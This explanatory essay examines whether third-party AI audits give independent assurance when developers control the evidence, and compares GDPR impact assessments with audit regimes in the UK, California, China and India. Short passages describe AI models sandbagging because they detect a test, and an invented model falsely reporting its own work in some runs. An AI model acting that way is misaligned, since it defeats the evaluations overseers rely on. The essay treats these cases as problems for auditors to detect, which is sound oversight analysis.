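# Independence of third-party AI audits that rely on developer-supplied evaluation data

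## What an AI audit is and what developers supply to auditors

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Most of the current debate about these audits concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. A pre-deployment audit finishes before the developer releases a model to the public or uses it internally, when almost nobody outside the company has access to it. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that outside auditors need either an invitation or a law that gives them access. Most of what they examine therefore comes through the developer: test results, records of the model's behaviour, documents, and the model itself.

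An audit should spare people from having to take the developer's word. When the auditor's evidence comes from the developer, the report may only repeat the developer's claims with the auditor's endorsement. The question is whether, and under what conditions, an audit that uses developer-controlled data gives independent assurance.

### Four terms and one invented model

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Heron. (This example, including its numbers, is invented.) The company says Heron cannot break into a well-defended computer network without expert help.

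To find out, its staff set Heron 100 hacking tasks and count the ones it completes. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. If Heron completes, say, 6 of the 100 tasks, the staff still have to judge whether 6 is low enough. Some months earlier, the same staff wrote down who might misuse Heron, how much harm could follow and what the company would do to prevent it. That document is an impact assessment, an organisation's own written analysis of the risks of what it plans to do. European data protection law calls its version a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, and requires one before high-risk uses of personal data.

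An audit starts from the company's claim about Heron. An outside firm sets a criterion for the claim (fewer than 10 tasks out of 100, using the tools a real attacker would have), examines how the staff ran the test, perhaps runs a test of its own, and reports whether the claim holds up. A hospital group that wants to use Heron gets assurance from the report, meaning justified confidence in a claim that it could not check for itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance.

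People in the field do not keep to these meanings. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that writers often use "auditing", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count the DPIA as an internal audit. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a policy document from the US government's telecommunications agency, groups impact assessments with self-assessment and separates them from audits. NTIA's usage is safer for anyone who has to rely on the result. A company that assesses itself can see more than an outsider can, but NTIA observes that it may be more forgiving. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for all these activities, as does the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

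Four parties have a stake in the Heron audit. The developer trained the model and wants to sell it, and the auditor examines it. The regulator can demand an audit and penalise a misleading one where a law gives it that power. The fourth party is the public that relies on the report, which includes the hospital and its patients, insurers, and people who will never use Heron but could suffer from an attack carried out with its help. They usually see a summary and little of the evidence. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party auditor" for someone whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist, and call a hired outsider "external". Developers commonly call both of them third parties, so readers cannot tell from the phrase alone who paid.

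Developers also want outside reviews for more than one reason. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, lists confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the company's expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them more modestly as "additional evidence" for claims. A security expert who helps a developer write harder hacking tasks supplements its expertise but gives the hospital no assurance.

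### What the developer hands over

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that a company could share with an auditor. Most of it comes in one of seven forms. They range from written answers, which let the auditor check the least without trusting the company, to access to company systems, which lets the auditor check the most.

Written answers rank lowest among the kinds of evidence that developers supply. For example, the auditor asks whether the company trained Heron on stolen exploit code, and a manager signs a statement that it did not. A statement that the audited company offers as evidence is called a management assertion. The developer controls everything in it, including how vague it is. The signature may make someone accountable if the statement proves false, but the auditor has nothing to test. Even so, auditors take such statements largely at face value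 in the lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

A reported score, such as Heron's 6 out of 100, depends on how the test was run, even if the company reports it honestly. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment needs to disclose alongside its results: which system the testers ran, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had and how they validated the results. The effort to draw out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation, can change the score greatly. Heron might complete 6 tasks with one attempt at each and no tools, but 30 with ten attempts and a code editor. The developer chooses those settings and which of its runs to report.

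A transcript is the full record of one run of a model, including the input, the output and any reasoning the model wrote along the way. It lets an auditor see how a result came about. For example, an auditor can tell whether Heron failed a task or refused it, which a score does not distinguish. Written reasoning can also expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions this benefit in explaining that several outside organisations could read its models' reasoning directly. According to Brundage and colleagues, however, pilots that exposed written reasoning tended to be narrow, with developers sharing fixed examples, for instance, rather than the reasoning behind every query. If a company chooses which forty transcripts to share, an auditor can learn what happened in those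 forty runs, assuming nobody edited them, but not how often the model behaves that way.

A test set consists of the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. An auditor who has it can check whether the 100 tasks resemble real break-ins and, if the auditor also has the model's answers, can rescore them. But the developer chose the tasks and may have trained Heron on them. A model that has learned to refuse only these 100 tasks will look safer than it is. Auditors can bring their own secret test set, but they usually have to run it on the developer's servers, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

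With remote access, the auditor can question Heron directly through a programming interface (an API). This is called black-box access because the auditor can't see inside the model. Cen and Alur regard it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, with good reason, because the same training data or design can produce many different models, while the replies come from the one being audited. They compare it to crash-testing a car, but they go too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Sandbagging can prevent a match, and so can the developer's choice of which version to put behind the interface. The obstacles Brundage and colleagues list include providers switching to a weaker model under heavy load without notice, and updates during testing that invalidate earlier results. The developer also sets the number of queries and decides whether the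 auditor tests Heron with its safety filters on. If the filters are on, a refusal can hide an ability that a determined attacker could reach.

Deeper access includes the model's internals. The auditor may see the probabilities that Heron assigns to each possible next word, the activity inside the network, or the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. The auditor may also be allowed to retrain the model a little to see what behavior emerges. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite evidence that testers who can see internal activity probe a model more effectively than testers who can only query it. Even with this access, only the developer knows whether these are the weights it will release, what filters and tools it will add, and what other models it has.

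An auditor with access to company systems can close part of that gap by reading logs, training records, incident reports and internal messages, interviewing staff, and deciding what to examine next. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer's premises or systems, could have this access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the heads of both companies said they would welcome embedded evaluators. The developer still decides what its systems record, and an auditor cannot ask for the log of a project that nobody has mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. They propose to address it partly by accounting for the company's computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as unexplained use.

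The ranking is rough. Release records, for example, are more useful than model weights for finding out whether managers overruled the safety team before a launch. Time also matters at every level, and Charnock and colleagues rightly treat it as a separate dimension of access. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government one, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

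### Four things that "independent" can mean

A developer who calls an audit independent may mean only that somebody else carried it out. The word covers at least four things:

- the auditor: whether the auditor is free from the developer in appointment, pay, personal ties and future business
- the scope: who decides which models the audit covers and which questions it asks
- the evidence: whether the auditor can obtain or check evidence without depending on the developer's choices
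- the publication: who decides what the public gets to read

Bogen draws a similar distinction and says that the assurance an assessment can give depends on who controls the systems it covers, its questions and the disclosure of its findings.

An arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others. In terms published in 2025, OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Outside teams use their own methods in its independent evaluations, but OpenAI reviews and approves what assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Assessors who decline payment are still under pressure, because access to the next model depends on staying on good terms with the developer, as Brundage and colleagues observe.

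Two more invented cases separate the auditor's financial ties from the way its evidence was selected. In the first, an unpaid university group reviews 40 Heron transcripts chosen by the company's staff and finds nothing wrong. In the second, a commercial firm charges the company a full fee, gets the complete log of 20,000 test runs and draws 400 of them at random. If Heron gave a false account of what it had done in 200 of the 20,000 runs, the firm should find about four of these, and its chance of finding none is under 2 percent. Nobody can calculate the university group's chance of seeing such a run, because it depends on whether the company's staff included one. The paid firm's answer therefore deserves more trust on how often Heron misreports its own work.

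The fee still matters because the firm might describe four false accounts as minor in the hope of winning next year's contract. But if the firm has to publish the count, readers can judge for themselves whether it is minor. If the log is incomplete, a random sample from it represents only the runs that the company kept. The university group worked for free, but that does not correct the flaws in its sample.

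### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information from auditors, including protecting trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial model. Even modest access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities the model returns. They also note that evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

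Security seems the stronger reason. To measure what Heron could do for an attacker, an auditor wants a version that refuses nothing, and an attacker who obtained that version could use it for hacking. Testing can also go wrong by accident. OpenAI has described how Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, ran cybersecurity tests that should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfigured environment let the models reach it. Auditors' requests for logs of real use raise privacy concerns, since the logs can contain users' conversations. Cen and Alur point out that in Europe even regulators must limit their handling of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate. Charnock and colleagues add the staff time that outside access takes up and a less respectable concern, that a company's reputation would suffer if worrying behaviour became public.

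They also think known safeguards can probably address most of these problems: non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire, reading rooms on the company's premises, and interfaces that let an auditor run deeper tests without holding the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors and prospective buyers. Some technical tools are less ready. By January 2026, one system for mutually protected evaluations, in which neither side has to expose its secrets, had worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside production.

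Concerns about trade secrets, security and privacy mostly affect how an auditor handles material, including where they read it and what they copy or print. These concerns can justify keeping the weights on the company's own machines. They do not justify letting the company choose the transcripts from Heron's test runs, which contain no customer data. An auditor can still draw the sample while working without a phone in a locked room on the developer's premises.

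## Carrying out an impact assessment under data protection law

A company has to write an account of its risks before an outsider can check it. European data protection law has required companies to do this for risky uses of personal data since May 2018, so regulators have had years to learn how useful these documents are. The rules are in Articles 35 and 36 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. They make the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, responsible for the assessment, so the company assesses itself. It does not have to publish the result, and in most cases it can go ahead without showing the document to anyone outside.

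Marlow, a company invented for this example, runs a social network with 3 million users in the EU. It plans to train a chatbot on the 600 million posts those users have written over the past ten years. Most of the posts are public, but some come from closed groups, including support groups for people with chronic illnesses. Some users were 14 when they wrote their posts.

### Whether Marlow needs an assessment

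Under Article 35(1), a controller must carry out a DPIA when a type of processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technology. Processing means almost anything a company does with personal data, including storing it and training a model on it. The assessment has to come before the processing starts, and one assessment can cover several similar operations. The GDPR does not define "high risk", but Article 35(3) names three cases that always count:

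- automated evaluation of people, systematic and extensive, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, or of criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a place open to the public

Each national supervisory authority, the public regulator that enforces the law, must also publish a list of operations that need an assessment, and may publish a list of those that do not.

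The lists leave out many projects. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, adopted a draft form for these assessments. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) includes a checklist of nine warning signs, including large scale, sensitive data, vulnerable people, combined datasets and innovative technology. Under guidelines that the authorities adopted in 2017, a project with two of these signs usually needs an assessment.

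Marlow's plan shows at least four of the signs, so it needs an assessment. Marlow should keep a short record of which signs apply and why. A careless Marlow might instead write only that the risk is low because users made their posts public, and nobody outside would notice. A company that wrongly decides it needs no assessment sends nothing to the regulator and hears from it only after a complaint, a news story or an inspection. This is probably the weakest point in the scheme, and better forms don't fix it.

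### What Marlow has to write down

Article 35(7) requires the assessment to contain at least four things. The first is a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including any "legitimate interest" the company relies on as its legal ground. For Marlow, this description covers which posts are used, from which years and groups, which contractor cleans the text, who can open the files, and how long copies are kept. Under the guide to the form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), the company also states what it left out of the assessment and why.

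A regulator would see at once that "user content" is too vague a description of Marlow's data. But if Marlow writes "public posts" and forgets the closed groups, somebody has to compare the description with the training files to find the mistake. Brundage and colleagues describe this completeness problem for AI audits, and data protection law has not solved it either.

Marlow next assesses necessity and proportionality, including whether it could build a decent chatbot from licensed text and volunteers' posts. The EDPB guide calls for evidence, such as which alternatives the company considered and how well they would work. A weak assessment contains only a sentence saying that good AI needs a lot of data. A reader can spot the missing comparison without access to Marlow's systems.

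The third element is the risk assessment, which covers risks to the people in the data but not risks to Marlow's business. The draft form separates harms that can happen even if everything works as designed from harms that need a failure or an attack. In the first group, the chatbot might tell a stranger that a named user has epilepsy, or the trained model might still reproduce an old post that a user has deleted. In the second, a thief might copy the training files. Marlow rates each harm for likelihood and severity, usually on a scale of two to five levels, and combines the ratings into a risk level. Under the guide, a very severe harm can be unacceptable even if it is unlikely.

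The ratings are much harder to check than the list of risks. An experienced regulator will notice if Marlow omits the risk of the chatbot repeating private posts, but will have little evidence to test a rating of "unlikely" against. Marlow may have little evidence for the rating either, because it must by law write the assessment before training begins, so every figure about how the chatbot will behave is a forecast.

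Finally, Marlow lists the measures it will take against the risks. For example, it might plan a filter that removes 99 percent of posts about the author's health. If 1 percent of the 600 million posts, or 6 million, are about the author's health, the filter would leave 60,000 of them in the training data even if it worked as well as planned. A good assessment includes that number, an explanation of how staff measured the 99 percent, and an account of what happens to the remaining posts, rather than just the words "sensitive data filtered" and a risk level lowered from high to low.

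The draft form helps a little. It has a column for whether each measure is planned, partly in place or fully in place, and the guide reserves the last label for measures with evidence that they work in live use, "not just on paper". But the company fills in the column itself, so the 99 percent figure remains management's unverified claim unless someone reruns the filter on a sample of posts.

### Who else has a say

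Marlow must seek the advice of its data protection officer (DPO), if it has one. A DPO is an employee or contractor who advises the company on data protection law and monitors its compliance. Under the GDPR, the company may not tell DPOs how to do this job or dismiss them for doing it. They are the closest thing in the process to an independent reviewer, and they can see far more than an outsider. But they have no veto, so if Marlow's DPO recommends leaving out the closed groups and the managers refuse, training can proceed. The EDPB's form has spaces for the DPO's advice and for how the company acted on it, so a regulator who later reads the document can see the disagreement if Marlow recorded it accurately.

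Article 35(9) obliges the controller to seek the views of the people whose data are at stake, or of their representatives, only "where appropriate" and without harm to commercial interests or security. Marlow could survey 2,000 users, or talk to the moderators of the illness groups, who would quickly tell it that members did not expect strangers to learn from their posts through a chatbot. It could also decide that asking would reveal an unannounced product. Under the guide, it should then explain why it did not consult them. A regulator could see from the written record that the explanation was thin, but would find it difficult to prove that consultation was appropriate.

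The process ends in a decision, for which the EDPB's version lists four options: abandon the plan, consult the authority, go ahead, or go ahead once stated conditions are met. The guide requires a responsible official, such as the managing director, to approve the document formally, though Articles 35 and 36 do not require a signature. According to the guide, publication may be good practice if the company leaves out sensitive details such as security arrangements.

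Article 35(11) then requires a review where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. If Marlow gives its chatbot access to the web or opens it to children, the old assessment is out of date. A review is also the first chance to replace forecasts with measurements. Marlow can ask the trained model 10,000 questions about real users and count how often it reveals something private. But Article 35 does not specifically require such a test, so a company can do its review by rereading its own assessment.

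### When the regulator sees it in advance

Article 36 provides for prior consultation, which regulators read as requiring the controller to consult the supervisory authority before processing starts if the residual risk, meaning the risk left after the planned measures, is high. The Greek authority, the HDPA, says consultation is for high risk that the controller cannot adequately mitigate, and it bases this reading on the GDPR's preamble. Read literally, the article is broader and covers processing that would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce the risk, which would include nearly every DPIA.

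If Marlow does consult the authority, it sends the whole assessment, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, its DPO's contact details and anything else the authority requests. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and it can add six weeks for a complex case if it tells Marlow within a month of the request. The clock can stop while the authority waits for information, so the total wait can exceed fourteen weeks. The authority can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. Silence from the authority does not mean approval. *Prior Consultation*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says the commission will respond within the time limit where the plan appears to infringe the law or the controller has dealt poorly with the risks.

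All of this depends on a rating that Marlow gives itself. If it rates the residual risk "high", it may wait three months or more and could face a ban, whereas a "medium" rating lets it start training on Monday. Companies that take the assessment most seriously are therefore more likely to face the regulator than companies that underrate their risks. The main deterrent to underrating is the chance of being found out later. The law firm Matheson points out that the authority may still review the assessment in a later audit or investigation, even if the company had no duty to consult.

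The threat of inspection gives a company a reason to keep a defensible record, and a dated document makes it harder to claim later that nobody foresaw the problem. But the threat relies on the company's fear of the regulator, so its effect depends on how often regulators act.

### What happened when regulators looked

A breach of Article 35 or 36 falls under the lower of the GDPR's two tiers of fines, which goes up to €10 million or 2 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The upper tier, which covers breaches of the basic principles among other things, goes up to €20 million or 4 percent.

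Facebook Dating shows how late a regulator can become involved. On 3 February 2020, Facebook told the Irish regulator that it would launch the dating service in the EU ten days later. The regulator complained that it had received no documents about the impact assessment, and on 10 February its officers inspected Facebook's Dublin office and collected papers. Facebook postponed the launch, released the service in Europe that October, and was not fined. Facebook said that it had finished its assessment before the planned launch and had shared it on request. Article 35 does not require a company to volunteer the document. The regulator could learn from the assessment what Facebook planned to do with people's dating data and which safeguards it promised, but not whether the engineers had built those safeguards.

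Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its Snapchat app and opened it to all British users in April 2023. In October the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice, having provisionally found that Snap's assessment before the launch had not adequately covered the risks of generative AI, especially to users aged 13 to 17. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a fine, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law.

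Regulatory pressure made the company think harder about children, which could be read as a success, but My AI stayed available throughout. A regulator can tell from the text of an assessment whether a company has considered what a chatbot might do with things a 14-year-old tells it in confidence. To determine how often the chatbot does harm, the regulator needs access to the chatbot itself or a properly drawn sample of conversations. Snap's second document could therefore correct a failure to consider the risks without establishing how often harm occurs.

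The harshest penalty came from Spain, where the data protection authority fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002 under Article 35 in November 2025 over its use of face recognition to board passengers. Aena had written assessments, but the authority found them inadequate, including on why face recognition was necessary when staff could do the job with less intrusive checks. Aena announced an appeal. Necessity is the part of an assessment that a regulator can best judge on paper, because it depends on the argument for using the system rather than on how the system performs.

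In September 2024 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google had been required to carry out an assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop its language model PaLM 2, and whether it had done so. The regulator can answer that question from dates and documents. However, Google had announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, sixteen months before the inquiry began, so any finding would come too late to prevent the use of the data.

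The other case is nearly the same as Marlow's. From May 2024 the social network X used its European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. The Irish regulator went to the High Court in August, objecting that X had processed many people's posts before giving them a way to opt out. X agreed to suspend its use of the data it had gathered between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the undertaking permanent, which ended the court case. An assessment that listed an opt-out as a safeguard would have misled readers about the first weeks of training, even though it described the plan accurately. To discover this, the regulator needed to know when users actually got the opt-out, and that information was in X's systems.

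### California's version

California's privacy regulator has adopted risk assessment rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses above certain sizes must assess several kinds of processing before they begin, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information and using automated tools for significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. The rules also cover training, but mainly for tools that make such decisions or that recognise faces, emotions or identities. A general chatbot like Marlow's could fall outside that part of the rules and be covered only because the posts contain sensitive information.

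| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The controller | The business |
| Who signs | The articles name nobody; the EDPB's draft guide calls for a responsible official | A senior executive responsible for compliance, under penalty of perjury |
| What the regulator gets unasked | The full assessment, but only if high risk remains | A filing with the number of assessments and the kinds of processing and data they cover |
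| What it can demand | The full assessment | The full assessment, within 30 days |
| When to review | When the risk changes, at the least | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change |
| Publication | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The first Californian filings are due on 1 April 2028 and cover 2026 and 2027. They fix one fault of the European system by showing the regulator which companies claim to have done assessments and which have filed nothing. The perjury clause also gives one named executive a strong motive to make sure the documents exist. However, the executive swears only that the business carried out the assessments and that the filing is true. The filing contains no risk ratings, so an executive can truthfully sign for a shallow assessment.

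California also requires a company that supplies an automated decision tool to give the buyer the facts available to it that the buyer needs for its own assessment. This is sensible, since the buyer of a hiring tool cannot otherwise know how its maker tested it. However, any errors in what the supplier provides will carry over into the buyer's assessment.

### Changes under discussion in the EU

The EU is revising these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. For impact assessments, it would replace the national lists with EU-wide ones and add a common template and method. The EDPB would draft all of these, and the Commission could adopt them. The legal news site Lexgo reports that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor welcomed the harmonisation but wanted the EDPB to have control.

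The member states have moved towards that view. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, would have the EDPB itself publish the lists within nine months of the new rules taking effect, with the national lists staying valid in the meantime. The Commission could formally adopt the template but would have no say over the lists. The EDPB's draft form is a separate project that does not depend on the new law. The EDPB took comments on it until 9 June 2026. Once the form is final, the national authorities are to adopt it as their only template or make their own compatible with it.

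These changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only once it has its own position, which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) expects in February. Until the Council and Parliament agree, Articles 35 and 36 apply as they stand. Even if adopted, the May text would not change the trigger for an assessment, its four minimum contents or the principle that the company assesses itself.

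Other parts of the Omnibus would affect Marlow more. Rudl reports that the member states want to let companies train AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, with a right for users to object. The May text would also tighten the duty of a company that found sensitive data in its training set by accident. The company would have to erase the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, shield them from further use and disclosure. It would also have to check regularly whether its measures worked and document the results. Marlow would therefore have to keep test results for the filter as well as the claim that it removes 99 percent.

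## Ordering an audit under data protection law

Marlow claims in its impact assessment that its filter removes 99 percent of posts about their authors' health, and nobody outside the company has tested that figure. Under data protection law, a regulator can order an outside audit of one company, or the law can require every company above a certain size to arrange one at fixed intervals. The second approach covers more companies but usually lets them choose the auditor.

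### Audits by the regulator's own staff

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every supervisory authority the power to carry out audits. The authority can order a company to supply any information it needs, obtain access to personal data, and enter the company's premises to examine its computers. National law sets the procedure for entry and may require a judge's permission. A company that denies access risks a fine in the GDPR's upper tier, which has twice the maximum for failing to write an impact assessment.

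Officials with these powers could check Marlow's 99 percent figure themselves by drawing 200,000 posts at random from the archive as it stood before filtering. If 1 percent of posts are about their author's health, the sample would contain about 2,000 of them, and a filter that worked as promised would let about 20 through. If it let 100 through, it would be catching only 95 percent, and the training data would contain about 300,000 health posts instead of 60,000. Finding the health posts in the sample would be hard, because someone would have to read all of it or build a separate way of sorting it. Relying on Marlow's own labels could hide the filter's mistakes.

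Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its law describes the audit power in more detail. Section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the regulator serve a company with an assessment notice, which can require the company to let officials in, show them documents and equipment, provide copies and explanations, and let them watch personal data being processed. The ICO held this power until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions.

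The regulator can serve a notice without first opening an investigation. The ICO's *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025), a consultation draft, claims broad discretion over when to do so, citing a 2021 tribunal ruling in a case that Eldon Insurance and the Brexit campaign group Leave.EU brought against the regulator. Destroying, hiding or falsifying material that a notice covers is a crime. If a company refuses to comply, the regulator can fine it or ask a court for a warrant.

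The notice has limits as a way to check a product before its launch. A company normally gets at least 28 days' notice, and an appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal decides. In urgent cases the regulator can shorten the wait to seven days, or to less if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offence. If Marlow planned to launch in three weeks, an ordinary notice would not give officials access before then. Officials cannot examine the company's legal advice on data protection, and they can interview only staff who are willing. A separate new power lets the regulator compel people to answer questions, but only where it suspects a breach or an offence.

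Most British audits are consensual, according to the ICO's *A Guide to AI Audits*. The organisation agrees to the audit and responds to the findings, and the ICO publishes an executive summary. In 2025 the ICO completed the last of 18 consensual audits of educational technology providers (ICO, 2025). The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual* reserves assessment notices, which compel an audit, for high-risk processing or repeated failures.

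An audit by consent can still be thorough, since the regulator's staff can interview people, watch them work, and take samples. But a company with something to hide can refuse, and the regulator must then decide whether the case justifies issuing a notice and perhaps facing an appeal.

### Reports from an approved person

A regulator's own auditors may know little about how to test a filter on 600 million posts. Since 5 February 2026, the UK regulator has been able to use an assessment notice to require a company to hire someone with that expertise, whom the law calls an "approved person". Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets out the procedure.

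The regulator first specifies the report's subject. It can also specify how the expert prepares the report, what it contains and when it is due. Marlow then nominates an expert, typically within 28 days under the ICO's draft guidance, and explains why that person is suitable. The regulator approves the nominee or gives reasons for refusing and appoints somebody else. It also makes the appointment if Marlow misses the deadline. Marlow pays the expert and can be fined if it does not give all the help the expert reasonably requires. Marlow must then give the report to the regulator. *UK data protection reform* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, compares this power to the one Britain's financial regulators already have to require a report from a "skilled person".

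Under its draft guidance, the ICO might order a report when, for example, a company's existing report is inadequate, a matter is too technical for the regulator's staff, or an independent third party needs to verify data. Marlow's filter could fit all three situations. In judging a nominee, the regulator may consider expertise, conflicts of interest, availability and cost. It expects to review the terms of appointment and comment on drafts. The procedure does not automatically rule out a firm that already sells Marlow other services, so the regulator has to ask about such ties and decide how much they matter.

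The power is in force, but the regulator had apparently not used it by the summer of 2026. In an update of 19 June, the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) said the regulator aimed to publish final guidance "before we begin using" the new powers, except in the most serious cases. The Act also requires the regulator to report on its enforcement work every year, which should make later use of the power easier to trace.

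### Audits that the law schedules

California requires yearly cybersecurity audits from businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers' security. According to Mondaq's *Independent Cybersecurity Audits Will Be Required for Significant Risk Under CCPA*, these are businesses that earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, and businesses above the state's revenue threshold that handle the data of at least 250,000 people or the sensitive data of at least 50,000.

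California's CCPA cybersecurity audit rule is in force, but no business has to certify an audit yet. Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) gives the first deadline as April 2028 for businesses with revenue above $100 million, and later deadlines in 2029 and 2030 for smaller ones.

The auditor must be qualified, objective and independent, but can be an employee. Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* explains that the most senior internal auditor must report to an executive who does not run the cybersecurity programme. That executive reviews the auditor's performance and sets the auditor's pay, if any. The business must supply all the relevant information the auditor requests and must not misrepresent the facts.

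The signed report, which has to describe security gaps in detail, then goes to the business's own management. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* notes that a business can reuse an audit it prepared for another purpose if that audit meets the same requirements. The state's privacy agency gets a certification that the business completed the audit. Wyrick Robbins' *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* correctly says that businesses need not send the agency the full report, although Loeb & Loeb's *California Privacy Regulations Requiring Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments* (2025) speaks of businesses submitting their audits.

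China's Measures for the Administration of Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits took effect on 1 May 2025 and combine both approaches. A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must have an audit at least every two years, by its own staff or an outside firm. Regulators can also order a company of any size to hire an outside firm if they find serious risks, if the processing may harm many people, or after a breach that affects at least 1 million people, or 100,000 if the data are sensitive. The company pays for the audit, sends the report to the regulator, corrects the problems and reports on the corrections. Marlow, with 3 million users, would not need an audit every two years, but regulators could still order one.

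India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires "significant data fiduciaries" to appoint an independent data auditor. The government designates these companies based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. Rules the government published in November 2025 require an audit and an impact assessment every twelve months, with significant observations reported to the Data Protection Board, the national regulator. Under those rules, the audit duty starts in May 2027.

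| | Regulator's own audit (EU and UK) | UK approved-person report | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | The regulator | The regulator | The rules, yearly | The rules, every two years above 10 million people; the regulator in serious cases | The rules, yearly, for designated companies |
| Who picks the auditor | The regulator, from its staff | The company nominates; the regulator approves or replaces | The company; an employee is allowed | The company; an outside firm if the regulator ordered the audit | The company |
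| Who pays | The regulator | The company | The company | The company | Not specified; in practice the company |
| What the auditor may demand | Information, personal data, entry to premises | All help reasonably required | All relevant information | Necessary support | No specific powers listed |
| Rotation | Not applicable | No rule | No rule | At most three audits in a row | No rule |
| Who receives the report | The regulator and the company; the UK usually publishes a summary | The regulator | Management; the agency gets a certification | The regulator, if it ordered the audit | The regulator gets the significant observations |
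| After a refusal | Fines; in the UK also a warrant | Fines | Fines under the state's privacy law | Penalties under national data law | Fines of up to ₹1.5 billion |
| After a bad report | Recommendations, orders, bans or fines | The regulator can use it as evidence for enforcement | The company plans its own repairs | Corrections and, after an ordered audit, a report on them within 15 working days of finishing | No automatic penalty |
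| In use? | Yes | Apparently not by June 2026 | First certifications due in 2028 | In force since May 2025 | Due to start in May 2027 |

### Which choices protect independence

Who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. Marlow would pay for an approved-person report, but the regulator can reject the firm Marlow nominates, so a firm that is lenient with Marlow cannot count on being hired again. The regulator also decides what the report covers, so Marlow cannot direct the auditor to its best-run system. Marlow would still make the nomination, and will presumably pick the most sympathetic firm it expects the regulator to accept. The regulator could remove that advantage by choosing the auditor itself, but it would then have to find candidates and compare prices, which the British procedure mostly leaves to the company.

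California leaves more to the company. An internal auditor there is protected from the head of cybersecurity by the rule on reporting lines, but not from a chief executive who wants a clean report just as much. The business keeps the full report, so the agency learns that an audit took place but not what the auditor found. The audit also covers only security, so an auditor could report that a thief could copy Marlow's training files but never consider whether Marlow should have included the illness groups' posts in them.

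California, however, has a rule on evidence that the others could copy. Audit findings must rest mainly on specific evidence, such as documents, tests, samples and interviews, rather than on managers' assertions. Orders by the US Federal Trade Commission against individual companies have contained a similar rule. California's rule would stop an auditor from accepting a signed statement that the filter works, but it would not necessarily produce a new test. An auditor who read Marlow's own test report and interviewed the engineer who wrote it would have two kinds of specific evidence, both from Marlow. A stricter rule would require the auditor to choose the sample.

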